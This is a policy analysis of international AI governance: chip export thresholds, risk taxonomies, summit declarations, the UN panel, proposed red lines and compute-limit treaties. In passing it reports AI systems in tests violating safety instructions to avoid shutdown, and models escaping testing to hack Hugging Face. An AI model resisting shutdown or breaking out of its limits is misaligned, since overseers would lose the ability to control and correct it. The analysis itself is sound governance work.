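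The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers that arrangement. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Computing power is significant if its combined TPP exceeds 12,000,000.

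About 760 H200s reach that total, as do 2,404 A100s. The rule still licenses the movement or transfer of a chip, but whether a licence is needed depends on who will use the chip's computing power. The users can change after delivery, so the rule also applies if a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

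Under the new threshold, "linked data centers" count together if they share work and data as a single system. Suppose a company rents 700 H200s to a Chinese developer at each of two sites. Each site provides a TPP of about 11.1 million, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their combined TPP is about 22.2 million, which is above it. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether regulators might treat their sites as linked, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers. Some operators may now design data centres to stay below the threshold, as Nvidia did with chips.

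Other boundary cases depend on who the user is. A developer might move its headquarters from Hangzhou to Singapore but keep most of its engineers in China. A Singaporean company might rent the chips and use them to train a model for a Chinese client. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies, which probably includes the second case, but an exporter may never learn about the client. Inspectors can count the chips in a building much more easily than they can find out who is using them and for what.

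BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. It called the products "super intelligence" chips, the term that the American and Chinese leaders had reportedly adopted in September. The rule used TPP limits to define which chips it covered, so the new name did not affect its scope. BIS also stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen with a BIS rule. This suggests that chip controls had become a matter for the government's senior economic and security officials, who also deal with China on other issues.

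### Dutch and Japanese controls on equipment

The United States can impose rules on advanced chips worldwide because most of them depend on American designs or technology. It has less control over the machines that make them. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment.

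The American rules of October 2022 restricted exports of certain machines to China, as well as supplies to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. BIS described many of the machines by what they could do. One item was equipment that could fill gaps narrower than 40 nanometres with tungsten or cobalt, without leaving holes, at temperatures below 500 °C.

Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls in 2023 after talks with the United States, but they wrote their own lists. Japan added 23 types of equipment in July. The Dutch list, which took effect in September, was shorter and mainly covered advanced lithography and a few methods of depositing materials. Neither government named China as the target, and both required licences for many destinations, although Japan made these easier to get for friendly countries. Neither copied the American restrictions on how a country's citizens could help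 Chinese chip factories.

The clearest difference between the Dutch and American controls was their threshold for overlay error, which measures how far the pattern on one layer of a chip is out of line with the pattern on another. The Dutch controlled certain lithography machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to machines with errors of up to 2.4 nanometres if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. This covered two older ASML models that the Dutch had left out, and the United States could require American licences for them if they contained any American parts. The Dutch government brought the two models under its own licensing in September 2024.

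Both governments understood what overlay error was and how to measure it, but they disagreed about where to set the limit. That limit determined how many machines ASML could sell and how much American officials could interfere with Dutch exports. The American rule also applied to more destinations, extending the equipment controls to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The three governments never needed a common text, so none could veto the others' controls. But for about a year, a Chinese factory's access to the two older ASML machines depended partly on whether American law applied to those machines.

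### China's objection

China has argued since 2022 that the United States uses national security as a pretext for holding back Chinese technology and preserving its dominance. In December 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. The United States replied that the organization could not settle questions of national security.

BIS's stated reasons are mostly military. In its 2022 rule, it said that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, plan military operations and monitor its citizens. One objection is that the limits restrict a hospital as much as a weapons laboratory, because TPP measures general computing power. BIS answered that China deliberately removes barriers between civilian and military research, which makes it hard to tell where a chip will end up. That is a reasonable defence of a broad category, but it would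 also justify restricting almost any useful technology.

The American documents contain some evidence for China's view. The 2023 rule cites a law under which national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology. IFP quotes President Trump as saying that only the United States would have the most advanced chips. American officials regard a lead in AI as part of their country's security, so the motives of national security and economic rivalry overlap. A government concerned only with military risk or its lead in AI would probably have kept the H200 chip restricted, so revenue and relations with China presumably influenced that decision too.

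### Lessons for negotiated thresholds

BIS replaced its first chip test after a year, while the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to correct their entry on intrusion software. BIS could act faster because it did not need anyone's consent. If the 2022 limits had been part of a treaty with China under the consensus rule, China could have refused to close the gap that let it buy the A800. The chip controls are good evidence that a negotiated threshold would need frequent revision, but not that states would agree to the revisions.

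The export controls also provide little evidence about whether rivals could agree on a number, because China had no say in the limits and accepted no obligations under them. A treaty would have to restrict both sides, and each would check whether a proposed formula favored the other. American companies had several objections to how BIS counted operations, even though they and BIS were in the same country. Chinese negotiators would have more reasons to object and access to similar technical advice.

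However, dividing chips by performance has given the two governments more to bargain over. IFP notes that Trump refused to let China have the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newest chip, in 2025 trade negotiations, but his government then allowed sales of the older H200. This middle position would not have existed if the only choice had been to sell all AI chips or none. Dividing chips this way could make issue linkage easier, because one side can offer a particular chip.

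The offer is worth less if the other side does not want the chip or doubts that it will keep getting it. China's ban on the H20 suggests that its government values a domestic chip industry more than access to a weakened American product. The United States had also restricted the H20 after allowing it for more than a year, and could do the same with the H200. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to give up little for a permission that Washington can withdraw on its own.

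## Lists of AI risks in summits and United Nations talks

Unlike the thresholds for AI chips, the lists of AI risks that governments discuss at summits and at the United Nations (UN) usually don't determine what a company may ship, so states should find it easier to agree on them. States have agreed fairly often, but mostly on texts that require little and leave out military uses.

### How similarly governments classify risks

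*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares eight government policies and 16 policies from nine AI companies. Two of the government policies came from the European Union (the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation), one from the United States (President Biden's 2023 executive order) and five from China. Researchers at Stanford, Virginia Tech and elsewhere went through every line by hand, recorded each risk it named and grouped similar ones. They sorted the resulting 314 specific risks into 45 categories, 16 groups and four broad headings.

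The total of 314 risks depends heavily on the counting method. The list pairs each kind of privacy violation with each kind of sensitive data, which produces 72 entries. It treats discrimination the same way, so unfair treatment because of caste and because of pregnancy are separate risks, which adds another 60 entries. Counting privacy and discrimination once each would cut the list to 184.

The American, European and Chinese policies had few of the 45 categories in common. The European and Chinese policies each covered 23, while the paper gives the American total as 20 in one place and 16 in another. It also says that all three governments shared seven categories, but then names ten, including automated decision-making, privacy violations, discrimination, unfair market practices and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. Even if ten is right, that is fewer than half of the categories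 that the European Union or China covered.

The researchers conclude that governments have room to cooperate, because the overlap extends to details. On automated decisions, for example, all three were concerned about bias, errors and a lack of human oversight. But the overlap is weaker than it looks, because many of the European categories come from explanatory passages with no legal force, and the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only seven. President Trump also revoked the American order in January 2025.

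Each government can manage most of the shared risks at home. The European Union doesn't need China's consent to stop a bank from discriminating against borrowers. International agreement matters more when conduct in one country endangers people in another. Of the ten shared categories, only the unsafe operation of autonomous systems clearly poses that danger.

Some of the differences would be hard to resolve through negotiation. Only the Chinese policies included "disrupting social order", which covers risks such as subverting state power. According to the paper, forcing companies to avoid some of these risks amounts to censorship. European and American policies focused more on AI that discourages people from voting. A program that helps citizens organize a protest could count as a danger under the Chinese category and as a tool for political participation in Europe, so a better definition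 would not settle the disagreement.

Agreement on a broad category can also hide disagreement about its contents. For example, every company in the study prohibited harassment. Their policies listed 11 kinds of harassment in total, but no company listed more than six.

### Two systems for one subject

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected published classifications of AI risk in *The AI Risk Repository* and tried to combine them. By March 2025 they had 65 classifications, containing 1,612 risks. They could not fit the classifications into one system because some sorted risks by cause and others by the hazard or harm. A cause such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" does not match any one item on a list that includes misuse and poor training data.

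They therefore built two systems. The first sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after developers release the system. The second sorts risks into seven domains, such as misinformation and "malicious actors and misuse", and splits these into 24 subdomains.

The first system did not clearly classify many risks. The original documents attributed 41% of risks to AI systems and 39% to humans, while the other 20% had a different or unclear cause. For 31% of risks, the documents did not make clear whether anyone intended the harm. Governments that used causes to assign responsibility would have trouble with cases like these.

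The second system only partly avoids the problem. An AI agent's attack on a hospital's network would fall under malicious actors if someone had ordered it, and under system failures if no one had.

Slattery and colleagues also found that most classifications were far from complete. On average they covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 19. About 57% covered the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons, but only 5% covered risks from several AI systems interacting.

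That weapons subdomain groups malicious software, autonomous weapons and chemical weapons together. The grouping is convenient for searching a database but would make a poor agenda for talks, because governments already deal with these subjects in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which have different members and decision-making rules. Delegates drafting a declaration also have to settle on one list, while researchers can keep two systems and use whichever suits the question.

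### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Since 2023, governments have held four large summits on AI. The table shows what the main text of each said about risk.

| Summit | Main risks named | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of the most advanced AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China |
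| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Help for non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | 27 countries and the European Union, including the United States but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access, market concentration, effects on jobs, energy use, unreliable information | About 60 countries and organizations, including China but not the United States or Britain |
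| New Delhi, February 2026 | Demands on energy and natural resources; unspecified "security aspects" | 87 countries and two organizations, including the United States, China and Russia |

The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The New Delhi text, published by the AI Impact Summit (2026), does not contain the word "risk" and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Most of its seven themes are about spreading the benefits of AI through skills, science, economic growth and wider access to computing. The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes this as a shift away from "theoretical hazards".

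Iran and Israel endorsed the New Delhi text, as did Russia and Ukraine. They could all do so because it commits nobody to anything. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the week produced plenty of investment but few binding commitments, and that some who hoped for real change in global AI governance left with mixed feelings.

The United States and China supported both the Bletchley text, which was mostly about severe dangers, and the New Delhi text, which hardly mentioned danger, so they could evidently agree on either kind of list. The growing number of supporters is not good evidence that broad lists attract more states, because Britain invited only a small group of countries to the Bletchley summit.

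None of the four texts contains commitments on how armed forces use AI. The Seoul ministers' passage on chemical and biological weapons concerned non-state groups. This made the category easier to accept, because all the governments present presumably wanted to keep such weapons from terrorists and the wording placed no limit on their own laboratories. But it left out states, which have the most money and expertise.

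### Why states refused

China took part in the Seoul summit but did not join the ministers' statement. The risk categories were probably not the main reason, because China had already accepted misuse and loss of control as dangers at Bletchley. But the Seoul statement was more specific and asked governments to work towards thresholds for severe risks, which may have influenced China's decision.

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, but for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He objected to the direction of policy, so a different list of risks would probably not have answered his objection. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal well enough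 with national security, which is partly a complaint about a missing category.

Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The United States' endorsement is easy to explain, since the text praises "industry-led voluntary measures". Britain's is harder to reconcile with what it said in Paris, because the New Delhi text contains even less on national security and nothing that makes global governance clearer. The missing category did not prevent Britain from signing, perhaps because it cared less about these omissions than it claimed, or because it decided that standing apart a second time would do too much diplomatic damage.

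### What the scientific reports cover

Two scientific assessments have developed alongside these meetings. The first is the International AI Safety Report, which sorts risks by their source. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, Britain announced the report at Bletchley and then commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Governments don't sign the report, so its writers could drop bias and privacy from the 2026 edition without negotiating the change.

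The second comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. The United Nations' *FAQ* says the panel has 40 members, with no more than two of any nationality, and that more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The panel will assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year, but cannot make rules or recommend policies.

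The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The report has seven chapters of findings on subjects such as the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, and child safety. Although the same scientist leads both assessments, the UN report sorts risks by the part of life they affect instead of by their source. This is probably because the UN panel has to inform 193 governments with very different concerns, and a health or education ministry can find its own subject in the contents page.

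The UN report lists harms that have already happened, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and deaths after chatbots reinforced users' false beliefs. It also warns that AI could help inexperienced people misuse biotechnology, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The report treats unequal access as a major finding too, estimating that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

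Including inequality may help the panel politically. Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that they decline if they lose the balance between them. A report on catastrophic risks alone might have had scientific credibility but lacked political legitimacy.

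### The non-military limit

The General Assembly restricted the panel to the "non-military domain". Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, confirms that the first report does not address military applications. The restriction probably made consensus easier, since Russia and the United States were then resisting new rules on autonomous weapons in the CCW.

The boundary between civilian and military AI is clear for a missile but much less clear for a general-purpose model. The panel reports, for example, that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. An army that connects a similar model to its communications needs to know this as much as a bank does. The panel can describe the behaviour, but it would presumably exceed its mandate by examining what the behaviour means for the army.

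State cyberattacks are another boundary case. If an intelligence agency used AI to break into a foreign power station, some governments would call it a military operation and others espionage or crime. The panel avoids part of this difficulty by describing those who misuse AI mainly as criminals, "bad actors" and private individuals, much as the Seoul ministers did when discussing chemical and biological weapons.

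The UN discusses military AI separately, and those talks have not gone as far as the civilian ones. SIPRI notes that in 2025 the Secretary-General published his first report on military AI and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026, but that many of the conversations about AI, peace and security remained exploratory. Separating the two domains let governments create a civilian panel without first settling the military questions. It also means that the panel's annual assessment covers civilian AI, the subject on which governments disagree less.

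### The Global Dialogue

The resolution that created the panel also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all UN members. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

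The organizers divided the discussions into four themes. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists AI's social, economic and technical implications and the gaps in capacity between countries among them. Another was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Nobody signed a declaration, but the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary that identified four areas of emerging convergence. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these were:

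- AI's promise for development, as long as states weigh its opportunities against its risks;
- the need to close gaps in computing power, data and skills;
- respect for human rights, especially the protection of children;
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to meet.

Loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons are not on this list, although the scientific panel warned about all three in the report it presented at the same meeting. Governments received the same description of the risks but did not reach the same priorities, at least not within two days. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* reports that civil society groups wanted the summary to include several prohibitions, including a ban on AI that applies lethal force. That ban would have crossed the line between civilian and military talks.

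The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, suggests that the new co-chairs use the panel's work to guide the consultations and structure the meeting. This is a sensible way to put neglected risks on the agenda. But the panel's seven chapters would then help determine what governments discuss, and a government that dislikes a subject would have a reason to object to the chapter on it. The divided UN committee vote on non-military AI in November 2026 suggests that states would not treat such choices as neutral.

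### Using a taxonomy to find practical measures

*AI Risks Taxonomy* (Puscas, 2023), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sorts the risks of AI for international peace and security as the first step towards confidence-building measures. These measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of military exercises, make states less likely to misread each other. Unlike the summit declarations, the taxonomy includes military uses of AI.

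This list has two clusters of three categories each. The first covers weaknesses in the technology and in how people use it, and the second covers effects on global security. The examples in the table come from Puscas, while the measures illustrate what negotiators might look for.

| Category | Example of the risk | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A system works in tests but fails in the field | Exchange testing methods |
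| Cybersecurity | Attackers corrupt a system's training data | Share warnings about new kinds of attack |
| Human–machine interaction | Operators trust a system too much | Compare standards for training operators |
| Miscalculation | Intelligence software misreads an adversary's intentions | Set up a hotline for checking alarming reports |
| Escalation | An early-warning system gives a false picture and raises the alert status | Keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions |
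| Proliferation | Software for drug discovery designs toxic molecules | Screen orders to companies that make chemicals |

Accidents often fit more than one category. In the early 2000s, the US Army's Patriot missile system was involved in several attacks on friendly forces. Puscas writes that operators trusted the system too much and worked with badly designed displays, but that the system did not technically fail. An investigator could place such an accident under human–machine interaction or, because it might have provoked another country, under escalation.

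That ambiguity does little harm here, though it would cause trouble in a control list. States can improve operators' training and set up a hotline without deciding which category the accident belongs in. Overlapping categories may even help, since a measure that addresses several risks at once is a good first step.

The summits provide almost no evidence on whether this approach works, because they left out most of the risks it covers. Agreements between the United States and China match it more closely. Their 2024 pledge on nuclear launch decisions addresses escalation, and the AI safety channel they agreed to set up in September 2026 could reduce miscalculation. Both came after UNIDIR's work, but decades of experience with nuclear weapons and hotlines had already given the two governments reasons to want such measures, so the timing is weak evidence that the taxonomy influenced them.

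### The argument for narrower agendas

In *Breaking Down AI Safety*, a Tech Policy Press article, Hung (2025) argues that AI summits try to cover too much. "AI safety" can mean anything from biased hiring software to human extinction, so people at the same meeting may be discussing different problems. As summits add subjects, participants give each one less attention. Hung would keep the large meetings but add specialized working groups and separate conferences on subjects such as fair algorithms or the privacy of training data. He expects consensus to be easier on these smaller problems and hopes the results will eventually form a general framework. Roger Fisher recommended a similar approach to conflicts in 1964.

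The later summits support Hung's worry about shallow engagement. The New Delhi declaration has a short passage for each of its seven themes, and most of these only take note of a voluntary project. The areas of convergence from the Global Dialogue are equally general.

The record gives less support to the idea that states agree more easily on narrower subjects. The Seoul ministers' statement named severe risks more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration had, and China, which had joined the declaration, did not join the statement. In the General Assembly's First Committee, the narrow resolution on nuclear command received fewer votes than the broad one on military AI. In both cases the narrower text also called on states to do more, so its narrowness may not explain the lower support. But this is also a problem for the argument for narrow subjects, because narrow discussions are valuable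 mainly if they lead to more specific duties, which states resist.

Hung's examples, privacy and discrimination, are among the categories that AIR 2024 found in European, American and Chinese policies alike, so a conference on either would probably go well. But governments can largely handle these risks alone, and talks limited to them could succeed repeatedly without making a treaty on weapons or loss of control any more likely.

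Hung also argues that AI is a tool, and that the danger lies in its applications and its users' intentions. Negotiators who took this too literally would organize their working groups around users and leave out systems that do things their users never wanted. Hung does include loss of control among the risks, and the UN panel's evidence of AI systems violating instructions is a strong reason to give that risk its own working group.

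### The argument for a framework convention

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, proposes starting with one broad framework convention and leaving most of the detailed rules to later agreements called protocols. The parties would also create permanent bodies, such as a regular conference, to keep the negotiations going.

Their main reason for preferring a single convention is political. If states negotiate separate treaties, the United States and its allies might write one about the safety of AI models, while China and developing countries write another about sharing the benefits. A single convention could cover both and so allow issue linkage. Countries that mainly want safety rules could offer access to AI, which would give countries that mainly want access a reason to accept the rules. They also suggest making access to markets or some of AI's benefits conditional on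 following the rules.

A two-stage treaty would also let states postpone detailed rules until they understand the technology better. Villalobos and Maas point out that multilateral treaties are very hard to amend, so a hasty agreement on one risk could leave a bad rule in force for decades.

The obvious danger is that the second stage comes too late or never. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. The first two protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is an encouraging exception, taking effect only four months after its parent convention. States often choose a vague framework because they are already deadlocked, and adding a protocol does not remove the underlying disagreement.

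Villalobos and Maas therefore propose a hybrid. The convention would have a broad scope, but it would immediately impose specific duties on issues where states already agree, with some way to check compliance. It would also list the protocols that states would have to negotiate, perhaps with deadlines.

The hybrid depends on finding issues where states agree on a specific duty. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions that call for AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and to respect human rights, and a growing view that some types of AI should be banned. But wide support for a phrase is poor evidence that states would accept a duty based on it. In 2026, the United States and China both endorsed a summit text that described nearly every project it mentioned as voluntary.

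The most specific overlap so far is in domestic rules on matters such as privacy and discrimination. A hybrid convention that began there might look much like the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of European states, opened in 2024. Villalobos and Maas say that its obligations mostly repeat established international rules. The convention also makes exceptions for national security, national defence, private actors and AI that developers have not yet released. These exceptions cover most of the concerns of a government worried about loss of control or military AI.

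The CCW, itself a framework with separate protocols, is another warning. This design produced a protocol on blinding lasers but has not yet produced one on autonomous weapons. A list of required protocols with deadlines might have made the parties confront that dispute sooner. It would not have given Russia or the United States a reason to agree unless the convention also covered something they wanted that the other parties could withhold.

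## Single-issue commitments, red lines and compute limits

The hybrid convention that Villalobos and Maas propose would need a specific duty that rival governments already accept. The best candidate so far is the nuclear weapons pledge that Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024. Campaigners have since proposed a longer list of prohibitions, and several draft treaties would limit the computing power that developers can use to train a model.

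### The nuclear pledge

According to the White House, Biden and Xi agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define "control" or "decision", or mention any particular system. The table applies their words to five invented cases.

| System | Does a human control the decision? |
|---|---|
| Software launches missiles when sensors report an attack | No |
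| A president orders software in advance to launch if an attack destroys the capital | Arguable, because a person set the condition but cannot reconsider |
| Early-warning software reports an attack and a president decides how to respond | Yes, but the decision depends on the software being right |
| Software proposes targets and a commander chooses among them | Yes, but the software decided which options the commander saw |
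| Software attacks the other country's nuclear command network | The pledge does not apply, because nobody is deciding to use a nuclear weapon |

AI could probably do the most harm in early warning and advice to commanders, because a president with ten minutes to respond has little chance to check the software's output. These uses would also be harder to negotiate over, because both armed forces want to detect an attack as early as possible, and neither could check the other's software without seeing some of its most secret systems.

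Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the pledge to reporters the same day. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said that "you need to start somewhere" and that human control was a straightforward principle to build on. He saw no imminent risk of either country handing the decision to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in these areas.

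The pledge was therefore easy to make because, like the ban on blinding lasers, it ruled out something that neither side depended on. But that cannot fully explain the timing. A reporter pointed out that China had refused a few months earlier to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul about AI and nuclear launches. Sullivan declined to explain the change, saying only that the two governments had not had this agreement when their leaders met in 2023 and had it now. China's answer changed although the subject was much the same, so something else must have mattered, such as the rest of the Seoul text or the value of a friendly gesture in Biden's last months.

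Sullivan also admitted that he had no assurance the next administration would continue the pledge. In November 2025 the Trump administration opposed the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, which asked nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps. That opposition is consistent with the Lima pledge, but it suggests the United States was more willing to affirm the principle than to accept instructions on how to implement it.

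### What later talks added

In 2025 the American and Chinese governments discussed AI largely as a trade matter, while bargaining over which Nvidia chips China could buy. They returned to safety when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of what they agreed. The American account announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese account refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House had said that the leaders agreed on the new term, but the Chinese government evidently did not adopt it in its text.

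So far this does no harm, because neither side has to do anything when an incident falls within the category. It could matter if they add a duty to report, since a driverless taxi crash is an AI incident but few people would call it a superintelligence incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in the same talks the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which may be more useful in an emergency than a channel for AI alone.

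In Shenzhen that November, Trump and Xi extended the principle of human control from nuclear launches to other military decisions, if Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account is right. This wider category is much vaguer. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports Bessent's insistence that it had "nothing to do with competition". There is some support for this, since he was speaking on 20 November, the day after the American rule on renting AI chips to Chinese companies took effect, and the dispute over chips had not prevented the understanding on weapons. Roger Fisher would have expected this of a subject that negotiators keep small and separate. However, the understanding is unwritten and has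 no agreed meaning, so neither side has much to withhold in protest.

Keeping the subjects separate also limits what negotiators can trade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But access to chips is the most obvious thing the United States could offer in return for demanding safety commitments, and his plan rules out offering it.

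### The call for red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced it at the General Assembly. The signatories asked governments to agree on international prohibitions, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organizers suggested eight examples:

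- giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches or other critical command decisions;
- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control;
- using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance;
- using AI to deceive people into thinking they are dealing with a human;
- releasing, without control, AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks;
- deploying AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction;
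- building AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization;
- building AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own models escaped from testing in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is close to what the signatories feared, but it is not clear that it would have crossed the line in the cyberattack example. OpenAI had not deliberately released the models. Hugging Face is not a power station or a hospital, although many AI developers rely on it. OpenAI could also dispute whether models that broke into one company were "capable" of disrupting critical infrastructure.

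Governments could cover the incident by prohibiting accidental escapes as well as deliberate releases. They would then have to decide how secure a test must be for an escape to count as bad luck rather than a violation. They would also have to decide whether the prohibition covers developers who publish a model's weights. Publication is deliberate and nobody can control the model afterwards, but the model may also help defenders find flaws.

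Read literally, the red line on self-copying would cover a lot of ordinary software. A model is a set of files, so almost any AI agent that can type commands and reach its own files can copy itself. Cloud companies also start extra copies of a model automatically when more customers arrive, without anyone approving each one. A prohibition only on copying against the developer's wishes would fit the danger better, but inspectors would have to find out what those wishes were.

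"Significantly improving themselves" is even harder to define. Suppose an engineer approves a research plan, and a hundred AI agents spend the night rewriting the code that will train their successor, without anyone approving the individual changes. Companies that already use AI for their research would say that approving the plan is enough, while people worried about losing control would say the red line should prevent such approvals. They disagree about how fast AI should develop, so a clearer definition would make their disagreement easier to see but wouldn't resolve it.

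The organizers can fairly reply that they were asking governments to negotiate and had not drafted a treaty. Weeks before the organizers' deadline, governments had not agreed on a general set of red lines. The red line closest to agreement was the nuclear example, which the United States and China had accepted in substance before the campaign began.

### How draft treaties define their subject

Most draft treaties avoid such arguments by starting with a numerical threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". It would set a threshold for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Above the threshold, auditors would examine the model and its developer's management and information security. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause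 the work if it found the risks unacceptable.

Compute is a practical basis for limits because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because it requires large numbers of chips that only a few companies make. Compute would be used to identify models that might be dangerous, and the audits would then establish whether they are.

People who favour thresholds disagree about how high to set them. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10²¹ operations for an international agreement, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The highest of these is 10,000 times the lowest. Laws have generally used higher thresholds, with 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in Biden's executive order of 2023. Some proposals have several tiers. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory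 train models above 10²³ operations, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The draft treaty published with it defines artificial superintelligence by the danger it poses, as an AI with such superhuman abilities that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system meets this definition, and a government that waited for proof would act too late.

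The draft therefore requires the parties to presume that a developer aims to create superintelligence if it breaks the treaty's training limits without authorization from the treaty's international agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats chlorine as legal unless its purpose is prohibited, and this draft does roughly the opposite with large training runs. A hospital that trained an oversized model without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, even if the model was meant to read X-rays. This rule avoids the argument about intentions that has troubled other agreements, but it may also put governments off, because their companies would face an extraordinary accusation if they failed to get a permit.

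In practice, then, the scope of this draft also depends on numbers. It would regulate any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, using the same formula as the American export controls. Each H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them would need a very long time to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, even at full speed:

10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 990 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 billion seconds ≈ 200 years

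A limit this low gives a large margin of safety, but it creates boundary cases among ordinary chip users. Two servers with eight H100s each would be just inside the limit, and adding a third would exceed it. Chips also count together if they are "physically co-located". Two unrelated companies that each rent 16 H100s in the same building could therefore form a single regulated cluster, even though neither can use the other's chips.

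### Frontier models below the line

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), says that the figure covers all stages of training and that many of the models used considerably less.

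A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed all of these models. This is a serious failure, because the threshold is meant to pick out the models that most need checking. It also shows how badly outsiders can misjudge a model's compute. According to a note reposted by the software developer Willison (2025), Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger. They may have been, but most of those released in 2026 were still below the threshold.

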